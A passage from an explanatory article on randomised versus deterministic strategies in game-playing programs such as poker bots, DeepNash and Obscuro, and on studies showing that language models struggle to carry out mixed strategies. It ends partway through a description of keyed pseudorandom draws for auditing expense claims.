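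Suppose a program solves the game again each time it has to act. In the first situation it happens to find the first equilibrium and plays heads. In the second it happens to find the other equilibrium and plays heads or tails with equal probability. Each choice is part of an equilibrium strategy, but together they give p = 1 and q = 1/2, so the program plays heads 75% of the time. A first player who always chooses heads then wins 0.5 per round on average.

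The same thing could happen to the claims agent if it had two offices and each claim went to one of them at random after the exploiter had chosen a queue. If one office always checked the left queue and the other always checked the right, each queue would have a 50% chance of being checked. If the second office then switched to choosing a queue by a fair coin toss, the added randomness would make the agent easier to exploit, because it would check the left queue 75% of the time. The exploiter would use the right queue, and the owner would go from earning 1 a day to losing 0.50.

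This flaw affected a published method, Online Outcome Sampling (2015), which runs CFR during play and concentrates on the current situation. Its inventors had reported that it would approach an equilibrium given enough time, but two of them, Lanctot and Bowling, later helped show that time alone wasn't enough. In the pennies game, each separate calculation produced a strategy with an exploitability of about 0.001. The strategy the method actually played, which combined parts of those strategies, had an exploitability of 0.17, even after a million rounds of calculation.

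Šustr and colleagues distinguish three degrees of consistency. A *locally consistent* program makes each decision in a way that fits some equilibrium, which guarantees nothing in games with hidden information. A *globally consistent* program makes choices that, in hindsight, all fit the same equilibrium. It can still be exploited, as they show with a program called PlayCache, which plays heads in whichever of two situations comes up first and tails in the other, and stores each answer. The two stored answers together form an equilibrium, but anyone who knows the program can win the first round by choosing heads.

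PlayCache loses very little in a long series, because it makes this mistake only once. An agent that kept no stored answers between conversations would do much worse, because every round would be a first round and it would always play heads.

The strictest degree, *strong global consistency*, requires the program to follow one equilibrium fixed before play starts. The program doesn't need to have that equilibrium stored. DeepStack keeps track of the hands it could be holding, given how it has played so far, and of how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. The new odds it computes for its actions must not raise any of those expected winnings. Moravčík and colleagues call the resulting strategy "static, albeit stochastic", meaning that the odds for a given situation are always the same and only the randomly chosen action varies.

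Libratus uses a similar check. While it solves the rest of a hand, it gives its simulated opponent a choice, for every hand the opponent might hold, between playing on and taking the amount that hand was worth under the blueprint. The new strategy is good only if playing on is no more attractive. Without the check, a program has to assume that its opponent has been following the blueprint, and a real opponent can profit by doing something else. Brown and Sandholm measured the difference in three smaller poker games, in mbb per hand:

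| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Recalculating without the check | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Recalculating with the check | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Recalculating with the check made the program less exploitable in all three games. Recalculating without it did best in one game but made the program almost ten times as exploitable in another.

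Šustr and colleagues classify both DeepStack and Libratus as strongly globally consistent. Libratus changed its set of bet sizes from hand to hand, which forced its opponents to keep adapting, but each new strategy still had to fit the values in the same blueprint.

### Poker with more than two players

Pluribus extended this kind of play to six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. It doesn't adapt to its opponents. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reported that it won 48 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals. Its blueprint strategy would have cost about $144 to compute at the cloud prices of the time.

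With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer has the guarantee it has in two-player poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm) illustrates this with a game in which several lemonade sellers each choose a spot on a circle and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller picks a spot from a different equilibrium, the spacing will probably be uneven. Parts of different equilibria can therefore fail to fit together across players, as well as across one player's decisions, and no single player can prevent the mismatch between players.

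Recalculating during play is also riskier with more than two players. With two players, whatever the opponent gains the program loses, so checking one side's result also checks the other's. With three, a change in the program's strategy can move money between its opponents and give one of them a new reason to deviate. Li and Huang (2026) tested this in toy poker games in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*. In 80% of updates in three-player Kuhn poker and 12% in three-player Leduc, unchecked recalculation noticeably increased the most any player could gain by deviating. The standard two-player check reduced these figures to 29% and 2%.

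They then proved an upper limit on the harm a given update can do. A program can compute this limit after each recalculation and keep its blueprint if the limit is too high. In their tests, this rule accepted no harmful updates, but it also rejected more than half of the standard updates in Kuhn poker. It has not yet been tested on a game as large as the one Pluribus plays.

### Current solvers

CFR is still the dominant method for large games with hidden information, and it now needs less hardware. Li and Huang's *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a version that runs on a single desktop-class machine and completes hundreds of rounds in the few seconds available for a decision.

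Other researchers are trying to do without a fixed menu of bets. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026), a neural network learns several bell curves over possible bet sizes and the odds of using each. To bet, the program picks a curve at random according to those odds, then draws a size from it. A single curve that covered both small and large bets would also produce many medium ones. After training on one graphics card, the program played about as well as the latest Slumbot. That result alone doesn't show that the program is hard to exploit, because an earlier Slumbot did badly against local best response.

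GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software, has a program that beat Slumbot by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands in 2022. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) offers the program as a standard opponent for testing others. It describes the program's exploitability as close to zero but doesn't report a measurement.

GTO Wizard acknowledges that matches against its poker program can reveal *value mistakes* but not *frequency mistakes*. A value mistake is an action that loses money even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking a reasonable action too often or too rarely. The program doesn't adjust to its opponents, so it punishes only value mistakes. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who picks each move at random with equal probability, but loses every round to one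 who notices the pattern. The two kinds of mistake correspond closely to the two ways an agent can lose its owner money, by making plain mistakes and by being outguessed.

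## How much does a poker program lose by playing deterministically?

DeepStack and Libratus randomize their actions, but a poker program can lose little by always doing the same thing with the same cards. In tests on real poker endgames, the best deterministic strategies gave up less than 2% of what randomized play can guarantee. Another program won a competition after its developers had removed almost all of its randomness. Part of the explanation is that a player's hidden cards can make their actions unpredictable to opponents even if the player doesn't randomize.

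### A bluffing game

Suppose the pot holds 1 chip, and the bettor has either a winning hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. Only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check or bet 1 chip. If the bettor checks, the stronger hand wins the pot. If the bettor bets, the other player, the caller, can fold or call. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes a more general version, which Ankenman and Chen named the Clairvoyance Game.

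Betting with a winning hand earns 1 if the caller folds and 2 if the caller calls, so the bettor should always do it. Bluffing with a worthless hand earns 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls. If the bettor bluffs with a fraction b of their worthless hands, they earn on average

0.5 + 0.5b against someone who always folds, and

1 − 0.5b against someone who always calls.

When b is 1/2, the bettor earns 0.75 whatever the caller does. A caller who calls half the time stops the bettor from earning more, so 0.75 is the value of the game.

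A bettor who always bluffs or never bluffs is guaranteed only 0.5, because the caller can call every bet in the first case and fold to every bet in the second. Playing without randomness therefore loses the bettor a third of the game's value. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2022) calls this loss the *price of determinism*. In the claims game it is 100%, since the best fixed action guarantees 0 and the coin toss guarantees 1.

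Now suppose there are two worthless hands, the two of clubs and the two of spades, and that each comes up a quarter of the time. The bettor bluffs with the spade and checks with the club. This rule is deterministic, but the bettor still bluffs with half of the worthless hands and so earns 0.75 again. Knowing the rule doesn't help the caller, because the shuffle now determines when the bettor bluffs, as the coin toss did before, and the caller can't see the card.

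The worthless hands can't always be divided in exactly the right proportion. If the bet is half a chip instead of a whole one, the bettor should bluff with a third of them, and the value of the game is 2/3. With only one worthless hand, a deterministic bettor is guaranteed only 0.5, a loss of 25%. With ten equally likely worthless hands, the bettor can bluff with three of them and earn at least 0.65, which reduces the loss to 2.5%. With 100, the loss is 0.25%. A Texas hold'em player can have any of 1,326 pairs of cards, so a deterministic rule for bluffing has many hands to choose from.

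### Which hands should bluff?

John von Neumann studied a version of poker in which each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1. Spears (2026) explains in *Limit Continuous Poker* that the bettor can play it optimally without randomizing, by betting with the strongest hands, bluffing with the weakest and checking with the rest. If the bet is the size of the pot, the bettor bets with hands above 7/9 and bluffs with hands below 1/9, so a third of the bets are bluffs. The caller calls with hands above 5/9. The bettor checks with middling hands because they can often win the pot without a bet, whereas the weakest hands almost never can.

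If the bettor can choose any bet size, the best strategy seems to reveal even more about their hand. Each size corresponds to exactly two hands, one strong and one weak. The caller can work out both hands but still can't profit, because they don't know which one the bettor has.

In real poker, the hidden cards also make some bluffs better than others. Suppose three of the five public cards are spades. If a player bluffs while holding the three of spades, the opponent can't have that card and is therefore slightly less likely to have a flush (five cards of one suit). Ganzfried describes this problem in Claudico, a program that played four professionals in 2015. Claudico grouped hands that had the useful spade with hands that didn't, so it made some of its largest bluffs with the wrong cards.

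A poker player's bets must contain strong hands and bluffs in the right proportions. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) argues that randomisation therefore serves a purpose and isn't just noise around an underlying pure decision. But the bluffing game shows that a deterministic rule can also produce these proportions if the player has enough hidden hands to divide up.

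### The price of determinism in eight endgames

Farina and Sandholm measured how much a program loses by playing deterministically in eight endgames from Libratus's 2017 match against professionals. Each begins when the last public card appears, so only one round of betting remains.

The best mixed strategy for an endgame can be found with a linear program. A deterministic strategy requires every probability to be 0 or 1, which makes the problem much harder. The largest endgames have nearly 500 million entries in their payoff tables. Farina and Sandholm compressed the tables by a factor of roughly 200 to 300, using the fact that the betting follows the same rules whatever cards the players hold. Standard software could then search for good deterministic strategies and prove a limit on how much they lost.

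| Bet sizes allowed | Upper limits on the price of determinism |
|---|---|
| All the sizes Libratus used | 1.10%, 1.16%, 1.18%, 1.42% |
| A smaller set | 0.94%, 1.00%, 1.60%, 1.74% |

The true losses from playing deterministically may be smaller, because the software stopped before it had found the best deterministic strategy. Farina and Sandholm used the smaller set of bets in four endgames because the software was still far from a good solution to the full versions after 12 hours.

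These results cover only the last round of betting, and only the player who acts first in it. They also assume fixed probabilities for the hands each player could hold when that round begins. A program that had played deterministically from the first card might have revealed more by then. If it always raised with some hands and always called with others, its opponent could rule out many of its possible hands before the last round, leaving it fewer to divide between bluffing and checking. A program could therefore lose more by playing deterministically for a whole game. Farina and Sandholm describe the amount of randomness that optimal poker needs as a long-standing open question.

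### Purification and thresholding

Another method, *purification*, takes much less computation to produce a deterministic strategy. It computes a mixed strategy and always takes the most probable action in each situation. A milder version, *thresholding*, drops only the actions whose probability is below a cut-off, then rescales the others to add up to one. If a program plans to raise 60% of the time, call 30% and fold 10%, a cut-off of 15% makes it raise 67% of the time and call 33%, while purification makes it always raise.

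Purification can produce a much worse strategy than the best deterministic one. In the game with a half-chip bet and ten worthless hands, a program might bluff with each worthless hand a third of the time. Checking is then the most probable action with each, so the purified program never bluffs and loses 25% of the value. A deterministic program that always bluffs with three of the ten hands would lose only 2.5%.

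Why would anyone purify a strategy, then? Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, argue that the exact odds may be *overfitted* to the simplified game in which a program calculates them, meaning that they suit details of that game that don't carry over to the real one. One of their examples, with numbers filled in, has these payoffs for the program:

| Program's action | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays M | Opponent plays R |
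|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 0 | −10 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the simplified game leaves out R. The best mix is then to play U a third of the time and D the rest, which guarantees 2/3. But in the real game the opponent plays R, and the program loses 4 on average. A purified program always plays D and loses only 1, the best result anyone can guarantee in this game. Ganzfried and colleagues also showed that purification can do arbitrarily large harm in some games.

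They then tested how often purification helps. In 1.5 million random games with four actions per player, they calculated a strategy while ignoring one of each player's actions, then played it against an equilibrium strategy for the full game. Purification improved the result in 17% of games, worsened it in 11% and made no difference in the rest. In Leduc hold'em, the six-card toy game, purification improved 19 of 24 strategies. The best strategy without purification lost 43.8 thousandths of a small bet per hand to an equilibrium opponent, while the best purified strategy lost 1.86 thousandths.

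But an equilibrium opponent, like GTO Wizard's program, doesn't adapt, so it gains from plain mistakes and not from predictability. These tests can't measure how much an opponent who studied the purified program would win from it.

### The purified bot that won in 2010

The annual computer poker competition had more varied opponents. In 2010 a team from Carnegie Mellon University entered two no-limit hold'em bots that had solved the same simplified game in the same way. One used purification and the other used thresholding with a cut-off of 15%. The purified bot came first in the total-bankroll event, which ranks bots by their combined winnings against all opponents. The thresholded bot came third in an event that repeatedly eliminated the bot with the worst head-to-head record.

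All the bots played each other, so Ganzfried and colleagues could compare the two directly. The purified bot beat its twin by 80 milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand and did better than the twin against all but one of the other opponents.

It still lost to both versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, by 122 and 220 mbb per hand. It won the event overall partly by taking about 8,700 mbb per hand from a weak bot, which would have lost only 750 by folding every hand.

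Predictable bots were also unlikely to be exploited in this competition. Developers of 17 entrants described their methods, and only two of those bots tried to exploit their opponents. The other 15 played fixed strategies, which can be mixed but don't adapt to opponents. The purified bot may have had patterns that a careful opponent could have used, but hardly any opponent was looking for them.

### How purification changes exploitability

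Ganzfried and colleagues also report the exploitability of two limit hold'em bots from the competition, GS6 from Carnegie Mellon and a version of Hyperborean, with different amounts of rounding:

| Rounding | Exploitability of GS6 (mbb per hand) | Exploitability of Hyperborean (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 235 |
| Drop actions below 5% | 326 | 244 |
| Drop actions below 15% | 318 | 259 |
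| Drop actions below 25% | 335 | 278 |
| Purification | 350 | 437 |

Moderate rounding made GS6 much harder to exploit, and even the purified version was less exploitable than the original. Hyperborean became more exploitable with every increase in rounding, and purification nearly doubled its exploitability.

Ganzfried and colleagues attribute both patterns to two opposing effects. Rounding makes the bot harder to exploit by removing some of its overfitting to the simplified game, but it also makes the bot's actions reveal more about its hidden cards. A program that bluffs with its weak hands 40% of the time never bluffs with them after purification, so its bets become a reliable sign of strength. The researchers suggest that GS6 had solved a cruder simplification than Hyperborean, so it had more overfitting to remove. Hyperborean's lower starting figure fits this, though two bots aren't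 enough to establish a general rule.

The same reasoning suggests that purification helps better programs less. Cepheus, which solved limit hold'em five years later, has an exploitability of about 1 mbb per hand. Purifying it could reduce that by at most about 1 mbb, and could make it far worse.

### Later programs that limit their randomness

Developers have kept using partial rounding. Claudico used higher cut-offs in later betting rounds, where its advance calculations were less accurate. In the last round, it usually calculated a new strategy during play and applied no cut-off to it. Ganzfried, one of its developers, notes that little theory explains why rounding works so consistently.

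Claudico lost to the four professionals by about 92 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands. Unlike most bots, these players adapted and looked for weaknesses. The main weaknesses Ganzfried describes are poorly chosen bluffs and misjudged pot sizes after unusual bets, rather than predictable actions. The match is therefore weak evidence of how much Claudico lost through rounding.

DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, rounds its move probabilities for a more practical reason: to avoid occasional bad moves. Stratego players can't see which pieces their opponent has put where, and a game can last 2,000 moves. A program with a 0.1% chance of making a bad move on each of its 1,000 turns will probably make at least one per game. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepNash drops very unlikely moves and rounds the remaining probabilities,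 but its developers avoided making it so deterministic that opponents could exploit it.

The strongest recent evidence for limiting randomness comes from Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) describe Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. Obscuro randomizes among at most three moves, and it plays a single move unless randomizing looks safe by its calculations. Over 1,000 games, it scored 70.2% against a version of itself without these limits. Zhang and Sandholm also switched off its other new search techniques one at a time, and none made as much difference.

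That opponent was also not trying to learn Obscuro's habits. The human champion did have a night to study the first ten games, but so few games reveal little about a program's choices in any particular position. Zhang and Sandholm still say that a strong player must randomise to some extent, because an opponent who has learned a deterministic strategy can easily exploit it.

### When hidden information can't replace the coin

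In ordinary chess, where both players see everything and take turns, there is always an optimal deterministic strategy. Hidden information creates the need to randomize. *Bounding the Support Size in Extensive Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Schmid, Moravcik and Hladik, 2014) proved that the amount of hidden information also limits how many actions a player needs to randomize among. In two-player no-limit hold'em, some equilibrium uses at most 2,652 different actions in any situation, twice the number of possible hands, although the rules may allow about 20,000.

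Some games with hidden information don't require randomness. In Dark Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's stones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) gives a deterministic strategy that always wins for the first player on a three-by-three board. On a four-by-four board, no deterministic strategy guarantees a win.

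Matching pennies is at the other extreme. Neither player receives a hidden card, so an opponent who knows a player's deterministic rule can predict every move and win every round.

A small amount of randomness gives a player only limited protection. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) studies how much a player can guarantee with limited randomness, measured in bits of *entropy*. A fair coin toss has one bit, a certain outcome has none, and a coin that lands heads 89% of the time has half a bit. If Even uses that last coin in matching pennies, Odd always plays tails, and Even loses an average of 0.78 pennies per round. Even would do better to toss a fair coin every second round and play predictably in the others, which also uses half a bit per round on average but loses only 0.5 pennies.

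If Even can make only ten coin tosses in 100 rounds, Odd can use the same method, listing all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses and ruling out those that don't fit what Even has played so far. Even can keep ten rounds unpredictable, but loses about 90 pennies overall. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) proves that if opponents have unlimited computing power, then in every repeated two-player zero-sum game where equilibrium play requires randomness, the amount required grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In some games where both players can do better than the worst the other can force on them, a fixed amount of randomness is enough for any number of rounds, because the threat of punishment can keep them to a predictable plan.

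Poker players get new randomness with every deal. An agent outside poker would need some other secret that keeps changing. The claims agent, for instance, could check the left queue if the previous day's takings were an even number of cents, and the right queue otherwise. If the takings are equally likely to be odd or even, this deterministic rule earns the owner 1 a day, the same as tossing a coin.

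The takings must stay secret, though. Valizadeh and Gohari proved that if an opponent can see part of a player's source of randomness, only the remaining uncertainty counts towards what the player can guarantee in a long series of games. A cashier who knows both the rule and the takings has no uncertainty left and can get a padded claim through every day.

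## Can language models carry out a mixed strategy?

To play a mixed strategy, an agent must choose the right probabilities and then act on them. Poker programs use a random number generator for the second step. The software that runs a language model already picks each token at random, but this isn't a reliable substitute. The probabilities behind those picks come from training, and they are often wrong for the game, even when the model has just worked out the right ones.

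### A game with one tempting prize

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested the two steps separately on six models. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are open-weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial, though none is its maker's strongest model.

For the first step, Foster used a lopsided version of matching pennies that the economists Goeree and Holt had earlier tried on people. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. In one version the prizes in dollars, with Row's first, are:

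| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time despite the $80 prize, because Left and Right earn Column the same amount, an average of $15, only at that rate. Column plays Left one time in eight, so Top and Bottom each earn Row an average of $18.75. Foster also cut the $80 prize to $40 and $20. In equilibrium, Column then plays Left one time in four and one time in two, respectively, while Row still plays Top half the time.

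When the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at the highest prize. Goeree and Holt's human subjects chose it 96% of the time. A Column player who expects Top plays Right and earns nearly $20, while Row gets about $10.

Foster read a sample of the replies, and all 12 from Qwen and all 16 from Gemma worked out the equilibrium correctly before settling on one action. One Gemma reply said that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Several replies for the Column player noted that Right has the larger equilibrium probability and gave that as a reason to pick it. Gemini chose Right every time at the two higher prizes.

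Haiku came closer as Column, choosing Left 17% of the time at the highest prize, where equilibrium requires 12.5%. But it chose Left 19% of the time at the middle prize, where equilibrium requires 25%, so its rate barely changed between the two prizes when it should have halved. Its choices varied because it happened to follow different arguments. In the sampled replies, it chose Left when it used the players' combined earnings to break a tie, and Right when it went by the larger equilibrium probability.

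### Effects of labels and listing order

At the lowest prize, Gemma as Row chose whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models that reasoned nearly always did too. Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, so each model chose Top about half the time. That split looks like perfect mixing, but anyone who knew the order could have predicted almost every choice.

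Other details that should be irrelevant also affected the models' choices, especially when they answered without reasoning. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Gemma, playing as Column, chose Left 21% of the time with the original prizes, 40% when every prize was multiplied by ten, and 25% when every prize was multiplied by a hundred.

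Raising the temperature helped little. Between temperatures of 0.25 and 1.5, the share of replies in which Gemma gave its less common answer to a prompt rose only from 1.5% to 6.9%. A higher temperature also pushes the probability of each choice towards 50%, whatever the correct probability is. When Gemma played as Column at the highest prize, the share of times it chose Left rose from 28% to 32%, further from the correct 12.5%. At a temperature of 2, 13% of its replies were unusable.

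### Following odds that someone else has chosen

Foster's second task removed the opponent and the prizes. The model only had to choose one letter with a probability given in the prompt, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter the rest of the time.

With reasoning, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time the two probabilities differed. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, compared with about 166 if it had mixed accurately. The six models' average errors across the nine probabilities were between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points. A model that always chose the more likely letter, and split its choices evenly when the odds were equal, would have an error of 15.4 percentage points.

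Reasoning increased Qwen's error from 9.1 points to 18.4. Gemma's reasoning often described an imaginary draw, such as a die roll, but none of these draws led it to choose the less likely letter.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same pattern a year earlier in eight other models. When asked to answer "1" with 49% probability and "0" otherwise, the models answered "0" almost every time. In a more practical problem, the models had to assign a fragment of genetic material to one of the two genes it could have come from. Five models correctly reasoned that they should pick gene A 40% of the time, but almost never picked it.

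The scores a model gives its possible answers explain why temperature does so little. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) examined GPT-4o, a much older model. On some of these tasks, its top answer scored more than 14 points higher than the runner-up. By the temperature formula, a gap of 14 gives a 70/30 split only at a temperature of about 17, and the service that runs GPT-4o allows at most 2. Even at 2, the runner-up would appear less than once in 1,000 replies.

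Asking the model to supply its own random number doesn't solve the problem. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of replies. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

### Alternation and quotas

A model that can see its earlier choices could correct their overall frequency. Foster tested this by having each model make ten consecutive decisions while seeing its previous ones. When the stated odds were equal, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time. But they achieved this balance by switching letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent who always expected a switch would usually be right.

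When the prompt asked for a letter one time in three, 44 of Gemma's 48 sequences contained it exactly three times. With independent draws, only about 12 would. So someone who has already seen the letter three times in a sequence can be fairly sure it won't appear again in that sequence.

Yang and Zhang saw similar corrections when they asked for several answers in one reply. When the target was a 49% chance of "1", the first answer was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". Asking for ten answers brought the average closer to the target, but the totals were still too regular. With a 15% target, most models usually gave exactly one "1" in ten, a result that independent draws would produce only about 35% of the time.

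*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) shows most clearly how such patterns can hurt a player. Copies of older Llama and Qwen models played each other at ordinary matching pennies for 50 rounds. At temperature zero, the three larger models alternated between heads and tails. Each player chose heads exactly half the time, but both players switched in step, so with two of the models the player who wanted a match won all 50 rounds. The other player kept losing even though its prompt said to avoid a match and it could see every past round.

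An audit has to count heads and tails and also check whether each choice is predictable from earlier choices, and from the wording and order of the prompt. The counts alone would show nothing wrong with these players.

### Possible causes

Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with one right answer makes models less likely to vary their answers. A model rewarded only for the best answer has a reason to give that answer every time.

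Jang and colleagues' results suggest that the problem starts earlier. They followed OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, and measured the share of its answers that would have to change to match the stated odds. This was 24% after basic training on text, 32% after the model learned to imitate example answers, 41% after it learned from people's preferences between answers, and 44% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The last stage, which is the one Yang and Zhang suspect, added the least, but this may be because the earlier stages had left less to damage.

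Further training on text alone doesn't seem to cause the collapse. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on large amounts of additional code followed stated odds about as well as the original, while the version trained to follow instructions did far worse. The original models weren't reliable either, so instruction training seems to worsen an existing weakness.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos traced a different failure to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", which pushed models towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They could strengthen or weaken this tendency inside a small Llama model, but that didn't let them control how it played matching pennies.

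Jang and colleagues propose rewarding models for the spread of a group of answers instead of for each answer separately, but they haven't tested this.

### Giving the model a random number

A simpler remedy is to let the model request a random number from ordinary software. Foster offered each model a tool that returned a number between 0 and 1. To choose a letter with probability 1/3, the model could choose it if the tool returned a number below 1/3.

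This almost completely fixed the second step. The average error on stated odds fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size. In the game, where the models had to choose the odds themselves and decide whether to use the tool, the results were mixed:

| Model | Decisions using the tool, two higher prizes | Top at the highest prize, with the tool | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
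|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 99% | 55% | 26% | Not measurable |
| Luna | 85% | 58% | 24% | Not measurable |
| Qwen | 62% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini | 62% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma | 7% | 99% | 24% | 11% |
| Nemotron | 94% | 53% | 56% | 14% |

The gains are percentages of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all the prizes.

Gemma and Nemotron failed in different ways. Gemma used the tool in 98% of decisions at the lowest prize, where it had no reason to prefer either action, but rarely when a large prize led it to favour one action. Nemotron nearly always used the tool, but as Column at the highest prize it chose Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. With the prizes in the table above, a Row player who noticed this could always play Top and earn about $31 on average instead of $18.75.

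*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) had already isolated and tested the decision to randomise. Two players each have seven horses of different speeds and secretly pick one for each race, using every horse once. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, and the program offered each model a random pick before every race. The two weaker models tended to ignore the random pick even when the prompt explained the equilibrium. The three stronger models followed it more often after the explanation, but dropped it against predictable opponents, which can be sensible.

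These models are now old, and each pair played only ten tournaments per type of prompt. Still, the newer models Foster tested differ in much the same way in when they choose to randomise. Foster recommends that an owner who already knows the right odds state them in the prompt and supply the tool, so that the model doesn't have to choose the odds.

### How much does an opponent need to see?

Foster's simulated opponent studied half of the replies to each prompt, 20 from each open-weight model and five from each commercial one, and then played against the other half. Without the tool, five replies were enough for the opponent to gain 16% to 26%. Foster doesn't report how the gain changes with more or fewer replies.

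When a model chooses Top 99% of the time, a single observation is nearly always enough to pick the right reply. Smaller biases take more observations to detect. If Row plays Top 60% of the time, an opponent who goes by the majority of five observations identifies the favoured action 68% of the time. With 21 observations this rises to about 83%, and with 101 to about 98%.

The small samples also make the results for Haiku and Luna less reassuring. The estimated gain against Luna was 3.7%, almost the same as the 3.9% against Qwen, but Foster had fewer replies from Luna and couldn't rule out luck. An opponent who knew the exact odds for every prompt might gain as much as 14% against Haiku or 18% against Luna.

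### Why language models lose at poker

Language models still lose to GTO Wizard's poker program, but by much less than they used to. In Provost and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 lost 1,362 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, and GPT-5.3 lost 160. *PokerSkill* (2026) tested newer models against the same program. According to Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL*, GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb per hand on its own and 57 with the PokerSkill method.

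These losses don't measure how badly the models mix, because only plain mistakes lead to losses against GTO Wizard's program. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 made the basic mistake of misreading whether its two cards shared a suit. The models also seem to consider only the hand they hold, not the other hands they would play the same way.

That second habit does make them predictable. Provost and colleagues charted what GPT-5.3 did with each possible starting hand and found that it mixed its actions much less than their own program did. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so an alert opponent could fold.

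A fixed rule that also raised with a few chosen weak hands would solve this problem without randomness. Provost and colleagues call the models "likely highly exploitable", but they haven't measured how much an adaptive opponent would win.

Matches between language models don't settle this either. Google DeepMind and Kaggle added heads-up poker to their Game Arena in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). As with the earlier competitions between poker bots, winning doesn't show that a model is hard to exploit.

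Another approach is to take the choice of action away from the language model. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that extra training improved a model's style of reasoning but left its play too inaccurate. They got better results by connecting the model to a solver.

### Noisy across wordings, predictable within one

An agent that gives different answers to similar requests may still be predictable, because the variation may come from the requests. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion surveys as various imaginary people. When they asked the same imaginary person the same question 50 times, 57% of these person-question pairs produced the same answer every time.

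Reordering the options, rephrasing the question and moving the description of the person had a large effect on how much the answers varied, while changing spaces and punctuation had almost none. An agent like this is vulnerable both to exploiters who keep rewording a request and to those who rehearse on a copy of it.

The same weakness can occasionally be useful. Suppose a language model runs the claims agent and always checks whichever queue its prompt lists first. If the left queue always comes first, an exploiter uses the right queue and the owner loses 2 a day. But if a separate program secretly shuffles the order each morning, the model checks each queue half the time and the owner earns 1 a day on average.

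The shuffle works only while nothing else makes the model favor one queue. Gemma followed the listing order perfectly when the prizes were balanced, but at the highest prize it chose Top almost every time, wherever Top appeared in the list. If the fine for a padded claim in the left queue doubled, a model with the same habit might check that queue every day, and the shuffle would no longer protect the owner.

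## Can an agent be consistent and unpredictable at once?

An agent can give the same answer to the same request every time and still be unpredictable to outsiders. Its owner can achieve this by replacing random choice with a calculation that uses the request and a secret number. Cryptographers and database designers have used the same idea for years, and attackers have found several ways around it.

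### How a keyed draw works

Suppose the claims agent now has a single queue and time to check 40% of the claims. As before, a padded claim costs the owner 2 if it goes through, and the exploiter pays a fine of 4 if the agent checks it. An exploiter who pads a claim therefore loses 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 on average.

A *keyed draw* chooses which claims to check in four steps:

1. The agent's software reduces the claim to a standard description, such as "employee 218, receipt 4471, hotel, $340". It leaves out greetings, excuses and spelling.
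2. It feeds the description and a secret key, which is a long random number, into a pseudorandom function F. The output is a whole number from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1.
3. It turns the output into a number between 0 and 1:

   u = F(key, description) / 2²⁵⁶

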